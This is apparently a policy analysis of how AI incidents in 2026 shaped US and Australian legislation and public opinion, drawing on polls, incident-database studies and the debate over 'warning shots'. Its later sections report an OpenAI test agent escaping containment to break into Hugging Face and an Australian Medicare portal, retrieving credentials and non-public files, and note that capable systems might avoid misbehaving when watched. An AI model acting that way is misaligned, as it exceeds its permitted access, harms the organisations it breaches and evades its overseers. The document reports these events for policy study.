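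In the week before 15 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. Other current and former employees of AI companies agreed with him, and Dario Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) credits the employees' warnings with reviving both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. 5 Calls' campaign page, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, also cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees raised similar concerns, but neither the letter nor the attack had brought that bill new cosponsors.

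However, the September warnings might have had much less effect if agents had not recently broken into several organisations, because politicians could have dismissed Coxon's fears as science fiction. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Most likely, the incidents made the danger believable, the employees' warnings made it seem urgent, and the proposals themselves mostly came from earlier drafts.

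In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several ready proposals by September, but its leaders lacked the political will. The elections on 3 November partly changed that. Democrats won both chambers, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran and two Democrats founded a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January.

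The new Congress could still fail to pass a strong law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill on incident reporting may have the best chance, since Clayton is also considering mandatory reports and Moran's version offers companies some legal protection.

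### What was binding by early December

No federal law specifically required an AI company to report that its agents had broken into someone else's systems. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted, and Congress had not passed a law on agents since then. Companies still had to obey older laws on hacking, consumer protection and liability for harm. California's SB 53 was in force, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, but all three predated the attack.

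| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposal | Independent | High |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal, in committee | Cited | High; the text predates news of the attack |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal; Trahan is revising it | Cited | Moderate; the attack may have shaped the 72-hour deadline |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Proposal | Cited | High |
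| Hawley's bill on agents and liability | Planned in September | Accelerated | Moderate |
| Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | Opened in September | Triggered | High |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Confirmed in September | Independent | Low; rests on one report of when it began |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Accelerated | Low; the employees' warnings were a more direct cause |
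| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations due about 1 February | Shaped | Moderate; the incidents explain its focus on reporting |
| Ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Published, voluntary | Accelerated | Fairly high |
| California's auditor laws | Signed; companies need not hire an auditor | Independent | Moderate |
| Newsom's order | Binding on two state agencies, not on companies | Accelerated | Moderate |
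| US–China incident channel | Announced, not a law | Shaped | Low |

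## Whether incidents raised public concern

An incident can affect politics without shaping any particular bill, by making the public more worried about AI and legislators more willing to act. In December 2026, AP described public opinion as part of the background to the debate in Congress and cited a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Other pollsters had found much the same share in February and May, before the summer's break-ins, so the September figure doesn't show that the break-ins raised concern.

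Concern about AI in the United States rose sharply in 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading, and polls showed no clear rise after any later incident. Concern is also different from salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes, so most voters can worry about an issue that decides very few votes.

### Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has the most useful long-running series of polls on concern about AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The wording has stayed the same since December 2022. The 2021 question also included an explanation of what AI programs do, so that year's figure is slightly less comparable with the later ones.

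| Field dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | About 10,300 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | About 11,000 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT's release |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | About 11,200 | 52% | 36% | 10% | ChatGPT's spread, Sydney, Italy's order, experts' warnings |
| 12–18 August 2024 | About 5,400 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Fake Biden calls, Taylor Swift images |
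| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Setzer lawsuit |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Raine lawsuit, Grok images, Tumbler Ridge |

The share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stayed within two points of that level for three years. As concern rose, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who felt more excited than concerned fell by five. Many of the newly concerned had therefore probably felt equally concerned and excited before, rather than more excited.

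Pew ran its December 2022 survey two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few people had used it, and ran the next one more than seven months later. Its figures therefore can't show how much ChatGPT's spread, Sydney and the experts' warnings each contributed to the rise.

ChatGPT's spread is still a better explanation for the rise in concern than Sydney. Anyone could try ChatGPT, while most people could only read about Bing's chatbot. Later incidents also did much more harm than Sydney, and concern did not rise after them. It was one point lower in the survey after the fake Biden calls and the Swift images, and another point lower after Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The first frightening story about a new technology may have more effect than the tenth, but that would make Sydney an exception rather than an example of how incidents usually affect opinion.

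The two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is too small to attribute to anything. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the 2025 figure also has a margin of error.

Pew's annual survey could still have missed a rise in concern. The 2024 survey came almost seven months after the fake Biden calls, too late to detect alarm that lasted only a few weeks. The question also measures how many people are concerned, not how strongly, so someone who was already uneasy in 2023 could have become much more so without changing their answer.

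### Signs that concern became stronger

Some evidence suggests that people who were already worried about AI became more worried. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the share rose 13 points. The fake Biden calls and the first lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots both came during those two years.

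Worry about jobs grew over roughly the same period and may explain the change better. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Overall concern in Pew's main question rose only one point between those surveys.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, is harder to reconcile with the idea that incidents drive opinion. The share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, despite the fake Biden calls, the Swift images and the first suicide lawsuits. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose during those years. Familiarity with AI seems to have reassured some people more than these incidents alarmed them.

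The share who said AI did more harm than good then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup probably did most or all of the interviews before the Hugging Face attack became public, because Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* was already reporting the result in late July. Opinion had started to worsen by March, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

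The largest increase in Gallup's survey was among adults aged 18 to 29, from 36% to 47%. The Raine lawsuit and the Grok images could have contributed, since both involved products young people use. But the share of this group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose by 13 points that year, to 75%, and the prospect of fewer jobs gives those looking for work a more direct reason to dislike AI than a lawsuit about a stranger does.

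### Polls on whether AI is moving too fast

It is easier to test whether incidents raised concern in the summer of 2026, because several pollsters had asked about the speed of AI's development earlier in the year. Fox News asked voters in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; sample size: *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked in early May.

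The best comparison is between two later YouGov polls with the same answer options. In the first, which began on 29 May, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The second began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,559 adult citizens, and 63% gave the same answer. With a margin of error of 3.3 points, the polls show no real change. That margin is wide enough to hide a small rise, but not a jump like the one in 2023.

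The September figure of 64% comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | Field dates, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, voters only | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
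| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The rows may not be directly comparable. YouGov's two polls in May and June differ by six points, although opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. Most of the difference is probably because nearly everyone in the early May poll chose one of the three answers, while about 12% of respondents in the next poll chose none of them.

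The same problem affects the comparison between AP-NORC and Pew. In February, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who chose an answer, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's September poll. The two organisations use different samples and wording, so the lower figure doesn't prove that concern fell, but it doesn't support the idea that the summer's incidents raised it either.

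Americans wanted AI development to slow down long before these incidents. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the same poll, 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

Opinion may have changed more within the parties than overall. The share of Republicans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56% between the two later polls. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans gave that answer, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. The samples for each party are small, so part of the fall may be due to chance. Still, President Trump had spent months arguing that a slowdown would help China, and some of his supporters may have come to see the issue in partisan terms.

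### The warnings of September

There is slightly more evidence of a change in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that this was up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March.

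A three-point change between polls of this size could easily be chance. If the change was real, the warnings are a more likely cause than the attack, because the August poll was already taken after OpenAI's admission. About 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

Incidents may have changed which AI risks worried people without making many more people worried. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many lost jobs, and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A year earlier, the leading worries among the 4,446 adults in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) were political chaos (77%)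 and permanent job losses (71%).

The two polls covered different lists of dangers, so they can't show that fear of hacking grew, though a summer of news about agents breaking into other companies' systems probably had some effect on the answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China.

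Public opinion was similar outside the United States. In mid-September Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, and between 45% and 51% in each country favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI. Because the poll was taken only once, it can't show what caused those answers.

### Whether concern faded after earlier incidents

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem but the public pays little attention. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that the problem can be fixed. In the third stage they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then gradually declines as people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, although programmes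 set up at the height of the alarm may survive.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt only a minority, if the arrangements behind it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. AI incidents fit the first two conditions well. Few people have lost a relative to a chatbot, many find chatbots useful, and the companies that sell them are powerful. They fit the third less well, because new stories about AI have kept appearing.

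The polls on concern only partly follow the pattern Downs described. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell for two years after 2023, then rose almost back to its 2023 level. Pew's measure hardly fell. This doesn't refute Downs, who was writing about attention, since people can stay worried about something they rarely think about.

It is also possible that incidents kept concern from fading. Without the lawsuits and deepfakes, people might have got used to AI, and Pew's figure might have drifted back towards 38%. The nearly flat trend fits both that explanation and the simpler one that most people made up their minds in 2023. Gallup's figures slightly support the simpler one, because attitudes improved over two years with many incidents.

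### How much AI weighs when people vote

Very few Americans name AI when asked, without a list of options, what the country's most important problem is. Gallup (2026) asks this question every month. From January to July 2026, no more than 1% of respondents in any month gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. In July, 28% of the 1,200 adults surveyed named the government or poor leadership, and 12% named immigration.

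Gallup's question understates the importance of AI a little, because someone afraid of losing a job to it might answer "unemployment", though only 1% gave that answer in July. The interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission, so they can't show whether the attack made AI more salient.

The results of the 3 November exit polls seem very different. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's poll said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues took the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy.

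That reading probably goes too far, because people tend to say that most issues matter when pollsters ask about them one at a time. In its exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

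Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of fear about AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, concerns that don't depend on an AI agent having left its test environment. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

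Opposition to data centers is connected to concern about AI. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represented voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices. Data centers are also one of the few parts of the industry that a town can vote against. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data center construction, but those results give legislators little evidence about whether voters want companies to report incidents.

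### Whether legislators responded to concern or salience

Politicians clearly responded to public attention to data centers. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers, even though Trump supported them. Abbott still lost the election. Other Republican candidates withdrew their support for unrestricted construction as the vote approached.

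Legislators seem to have responded to public concern about AI safety only when doing so was easy. Concern helps to explain why bills on sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots passed almost without opposition, since few politicians want to defend either. It can't explain when they passed, because it had been nearly constant since 2023. In July, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but this did little to help the AI Kill Switch Act that summer.

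Public concern has also had little effect when a governor or president sided with the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year after the poll in which 72% of voters wanted AI to slow down. Trump kept opposing new rules even though 67% of Americans in AP-NORC's September poll disapproved of how he handled AI. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so politicians who opposed a safety bill had little reason to fear losing their seats over it.

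## Why some incidents change rules and most do not

Most AI incidents get a few news stories and lead to no recorded change. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied what happens after incidents, using a March 2025 download of the AI Incident Database that contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Only 48 of the incidents (5%) had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a response.

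### What followed the incidents in the database

Richards and colleagues sorted the incidents by who built the AI system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with responses, and compared similar incidents that did and did not get a response.

The 5% figure is based on reports tagged as a "response", not on rule changes. The editors defined a response as a public acknowledgement from whoever was responsible, and they began tagging only in 2023. Just five of the 163 tagged reports fit this definition, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay. The others mostly record a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, or what victims, schools and legislators did. A tag may therefore stand for an apology, a police investigation or a bill in Congress.

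Deepfakes stood out for how often they led to responses. They made up about 80% of the incidents in which nobody had identified either the developer of the AI system or the person who used it. These incidents were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Roughly 14 of the 90 had a response, or 15%, compared with less than 4% of incidents in which the same organisation had built and used the system. The fake nudes at Westfield High School alone had 21 tagged reports, which cover the case as it went from angry parents to the police, the state legislature and Congress.

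Richards and colleagues think a lack of recourse explains the pattern. A victim who can't find out who made a deepfake has nobody to sue, and so turns to legislators. This is plausible, but fourteen incidents are too few to be strong evidence for it. The editors also started tagging at about the time image generators became cheap, so they probably tagged deepfake cases more often than older kinds of incident.

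A database built from news reports has other problems. Journalists prefer surprising stories, and a few people submit a large share of the reports, so their choices strongly affect what the database contains. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when the articles offered nothing new or when they ran out of time.

The number of recorded incidents can rise while the danger falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives the example of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that had to suspend its service in October 2023. Recorded incidents then rose because of the press coverage, while Cruise's collisions in official records dropped to almost zero. The study also compared the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes and new regulations. It found no statistically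 significant change in reported risk after any of them.

### What federal officials cited

Schiff looked at which events federal officials mentioned when they explained their plans for AI. Forty of the 63 documents he studied cited at least one event of a kind he calls traditional, such as a technical advance, a military development or a computer's victory in a game. Only ten cited a scandal, a disaster or a protest. Such events accounted for about a dozen of the 274 mentions of events.

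Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents but hardly ever mentioned the wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes that journalists had reported by then. It seems that a concern such as fairness can get onto the government's agenda without a scandal.

Schiff's results have limits too. He did all the coding himself, and his documents come from the executive branch, which he suspects is less inclined than legislators to bring up scandals. His definition of a focusing event is also much looser than Birkland's, which requires harm or the threat of it and so would exclude a computer winning at a game. The looser definition inflates the share of traditional events, so the count of ten documents out of 63 is more useful. The documents also end in 2020, before chatbot deaths and rogue agents were in the news.

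### Victims and culprits

An incident seems more likely to change the law when it has a named victim. The cases behind the Take It Down Act and California's Adam's Law both involved teenagers whose parents campaigned for legislation. Politicians make exceptions for such laws even when they oppose most AI regulation. During Senate negotiations over the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to exempt rules on child safety and on creators' likenesses, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Blackburn abandoned the deal after a legal analysis suggested that the exemption might not work as she intended.

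Elaine Herzberg's name was widely known, but Congress passed no law on testing self-driving cars after her death. The House has never voted on the bill that followed the fake images of Taylor Swift, one of the most famous people in the world. Richards and colleagues found only one tagged response among the typical cases in which a government agency had used AI on the public, although some of these had led to wrongful arrests. The Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

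A better predictor may be a sympathetic victim, or a victim's relative, who is willing to lobby for months or years, as Francesca Mani, Elliston Berry and Megan Garcia did. After the attack on Hugging Face, neither that company nor OpenAI called for regulation. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype* (Klonick, 2026), a law professor's commentary on the attack, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

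Incidents are sometimes more likely to bring change when it is clear who is responsible. Shaffer Shane attributes the success of the campaign against Twitter's cropping algorithm partly to the form of the test. Anyone could repeat it with their own pictures, and each result could be traced to a single algorithm rather than a complicated system of people and software, so Twitter could hardly blame anyone else. Uber and X also had to change products that everybody knew were theirs.

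The deepfake figures count against this explanation, and so does the FCC's ruling on cloned voices, which came out 15 days before the public learned that Steve Kramer was behind the fake Biden calls. One way to reconcile the evidence is that people put pressure on the culprit when they know who it is. The company changes its product or a regulator fines it, and there is less demand for a new law. If nobody knows who did it, people can only complain to legislators. The chatbot cases don't fit this well, because states passed laws even though everyone knew that OpenAI ran ChatGPT.

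People may also disagree about who the culprit is. Richards and colleagues note that the public usually blames human drivers for crashes involving self-driving systems. After Teslas on Autopilot hit several parked emergency vehicles, some journalists began blaming Tesla.

### Existing laws and ready bills

Nearly all of the fastest government responses relied on existing laws, which let officials act without a legislative vote while the incident was still in the news. The FCC took 18 days to rule on cloned voices, and Italy's data protection authority took ten days to act after the ChatGPT leak. About five weeks after the Grok scandal began, British ministers brought into force an offence that Parliament had already passed.

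A ready bill can still fail if the White House opposes it. In early 2026, Utah had a bill, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the Trump administration then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

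No major incident was adding pressure to pass Fiefia's bill, so its failure doesn't show how a ready bill fares after one. Nathaniel Moran's federal bill on incident reporting is a better test because it closely matched the Hugging Face attack, and it was still only a proposal in December. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes shows that legislators can also act without a ready text if they have a related bill open for amendment.

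Incidents look more influential than they are when a bill has already been drafted. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called OpenAI's escaped model "the trigger" for the AI Kill Switch Act, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that the bill was drafted before news of the attack broke.

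### Narrow targets and low costs

Narrow rules have fewer opponents. Governor Newsom signed 17 narrow AI bills in the weeks around his veto of the much broader SB 1047. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the GUARD Act before approving it unanimously.

Still, narrow proposals often fail. Congress has not banned deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, though such a ban would be very narrow. Broad proposals sometimes pass, like the EU AI Act and New York's chatbot law, which covers nearly any chatbot that minors might use. Sponsors also tend to narrow a bill to win votes, so some rules may have become narrow on the way to passing rather than passed because they were narrow from the start.

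Cost to the industry has a clearer effect, mostly on how strong a rule is. Microsoft could limit Bing's conversations within a day of the Sydney column because few people had long ones. California passed its frontier model law after legislators dropped requirements for safety testing and a shutdown switch. But Character.AI gave up its main attraction for users under 18, and New York's legislature passed its chatbot law unanimously over the industry's objections. Companies that fail to block a rule can often still win concessions on what it requires.

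None of these factors separates the successes from the failures by itself, and with so few cases it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. Having an existing law seems to matter most for changing rules quickly, and having victims who keep pressing for one seems to matter most for getting a new law. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this. The culprit was clear and bills were ready, but the victim wasn't asking for a law, the main proposals covered whole companies or models, and complying with them would have been expensive.

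### The dispute over warning shots

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether a smaller failure would help prevent it. Those who think it would help hold a view close to Kingdon's theory of policy windows. They assume that a concrete event will persuade people whom arguments have not, and that somebody will have a workable proposal ready. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) adds that early warnings are the most useful, because the failure is easier to contain and people have longer to act on it.

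Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the first assumption. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the rest can't agree on what it means.

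Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would prove, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to do most of the persuading beforehand. She cites ChatGPT as a warning that worked. She had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, and when one did, she left her job to campaign.

Gwern Branwen, whom a reader quoted in the discussion of Elmore's essay, argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can take it as evidence that things are fine. The company patches the fault, people get used to the behaviour, and the next instance is no longer news. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, after which investigators usually find a string of near misses that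 everybody had ignored.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI development, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that an AI system weak enough to fail visibly is not the most dangerous kind, so people may learn the wrong lesson from the failure. After an attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, AI companies might argue for building better defensive AI even faster. The supplement also points out that governments did little to restrict the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause.

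Another of its examples, though grim, supports the hopeful side by showing that a crisis can create an opportunity for a proposal prepared in advance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used them to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the doubts in a mathematical model where developers race to build AI with human-level general abilities and the winner takes nearly everything. In a disaster, every developer loses the same amount, D, whoever causes it. Each developer compares its payoff from leading the race, L, with its payoff from following, F. The point where L equals F determines when a developer makes its move, and D doesn't affect that point because it enters both payoffs in the same way. A warning shot that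 raises everyone's estimate of D therefore doesn't slow the race. It can even speed up the race if developers think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. The exception is a warning severe enough that governments introduce liability, so that whoever causes the disaster pays more than the others.

The model's assumption that a disaster harms all competitors equally fits an extinction-level disaster better than a limited one. The Hugging Face attack hurt OpenAI more than its competitors. But most of OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, which looks more like the race in the model than a lasting slowdown.

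### How these views fared in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour before the July attack fits Gwern's account very well, since the company treated the early warnings as faults to repair and resumed its tests. It became much more cautious only after the attack. Gwern could reply that the attack did real harm and so was more than a warning shot. But if an event stops counting as a warning shot once it does enough harm to change minds, his account is hard to disprove.

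The sceptics were mostly right about everyone else. Klonick describes three reactions to the attack. Admirers of AI were impressed, and groups worried about extinction renewed their call for an international ban on superintelligence. Security specialists blamed OpenAI's containment, and one described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Each group found support for what it probably already thought. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast did not rise, and many of the members of Congress who cited the attack had already been working on AI bills.

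Newsom is the best counterexample. In September he asked for proposals on a kill switch and outside evaluators, ideas he had rejected along with SB 1047. But the AI companies' employees had already issued their warnings by then, so his request can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

The hopeful side was right that proposals would be ready, but no federal law had passed by early December. The new Democratic majorities may change that, though AP expects them to have difficulty, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

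Both sides agree that someone has to prepare for an incident, but they disagree about whether preparing bills is enough or people must be prepared too. The AI Kill Switch Act was ready in July but gained support only after the employees' warnings in September. This supports Elmore's view more than the hopeful one, although it is also consistent with Kingdon's theory, which requires political will as well.

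There may also be fewer warnings in future, which Carlsmith expects as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer. A system that plans well could avoid misbehaving when people are likely to catch it. If so, a year without incidents would be weak evidence that AI systems are safe.

### Whether rules made after an event fit only that event

A common objection to basing rules on incidents is that the rules fit the last failure and miss larger risks. Klonick makes a version of this argument about the AI Kill Switch Act. She thinks OpenAI's description of the attack advertised how powerful its models were, which encouraged legislators to look for a way to stop an overpowerful machine. In her view, the actual problem was that the company had lowered its own safeguards and contained its tests badly. A kill switch would not fix that, and most existing and proposed AI rules do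 not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Klonick also worries that bad rules last. Her example is website cookie notices, which many people consider ineffective but which have proved very hard to replace.

She is right that the Act fits the attack badly, but haste can't be the reason, because the draft came before the news. California legislators also wrote SB 53 in advance, and it might not cover such an attack either. The voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October fit the attack much better, because the agencies could study what had gone wrong.

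Rules that follow an event can also apply well beyond it. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required a safety review of all new drugs rather than just banning one solvent. The chatbot laws better support the objection, since the strictest ones protect only minors although many of the dead were adults.

The objection is strongest for dangers without smaller incidents to learn from. Practices for containing agents during tests will not stop a customer from using a model to design a biological weapon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom received before he signed SB 53, recommends rules that also address risks "that have not yet been observed in the world". The report leaves open whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but concludes that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they are.

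Waiting could also leave governments unable to act. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that restraining AI will become harder, and perhaps impossible, as powerful hardware spreads and algorithms improve. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model could have the same effect. Governments may not know when restraint has become impossible, so he recommends measures that would keep it possible and sacrifice fairly little today.

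Klonick's warning about rules that are hard to replace applies to early rules as well as hasty ones. Legislators who act before an incident must guess which failure will come, and a rule based on a wrong guess may stay in force for decades. Some of the measures she prefers, particularly incident reporting and independent audits, depend less on guessing because they would help officials learn about whichever failures occur. But they would not stop a catastrophe that comes without a smaller failure first, and a reporting rule is of little use if companies can keep incidents secret.

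## What happens when an incident stays hidden

An incident that nobody reveals can't worry the public or give a legislator a reason to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The breach had no effect on Australian policy until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. Within a week, the government had set up a taskforce and OpenAI had apologized.

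### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In the early hours of 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

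OpenAI discovered the breach only because it reviewed earlier training and tests after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

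Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to OpenAI's email. OpenAI took about 55 of those days to record the incident, so poor monitoring caused more of the delay than slow reporting did. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

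The email still seems to have got an important fact wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. But OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI also disclosed in the statement that its models had accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies, though some of what they accessed was probably public anyway.

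The Australian government was also slow to publicise the breach. One of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Officials had a good reason to keep quiet while the portal was still open to attack. That reason was much weaker after they took the portal offline on 15 September, but the public didn't learn of the breach for another eight days.

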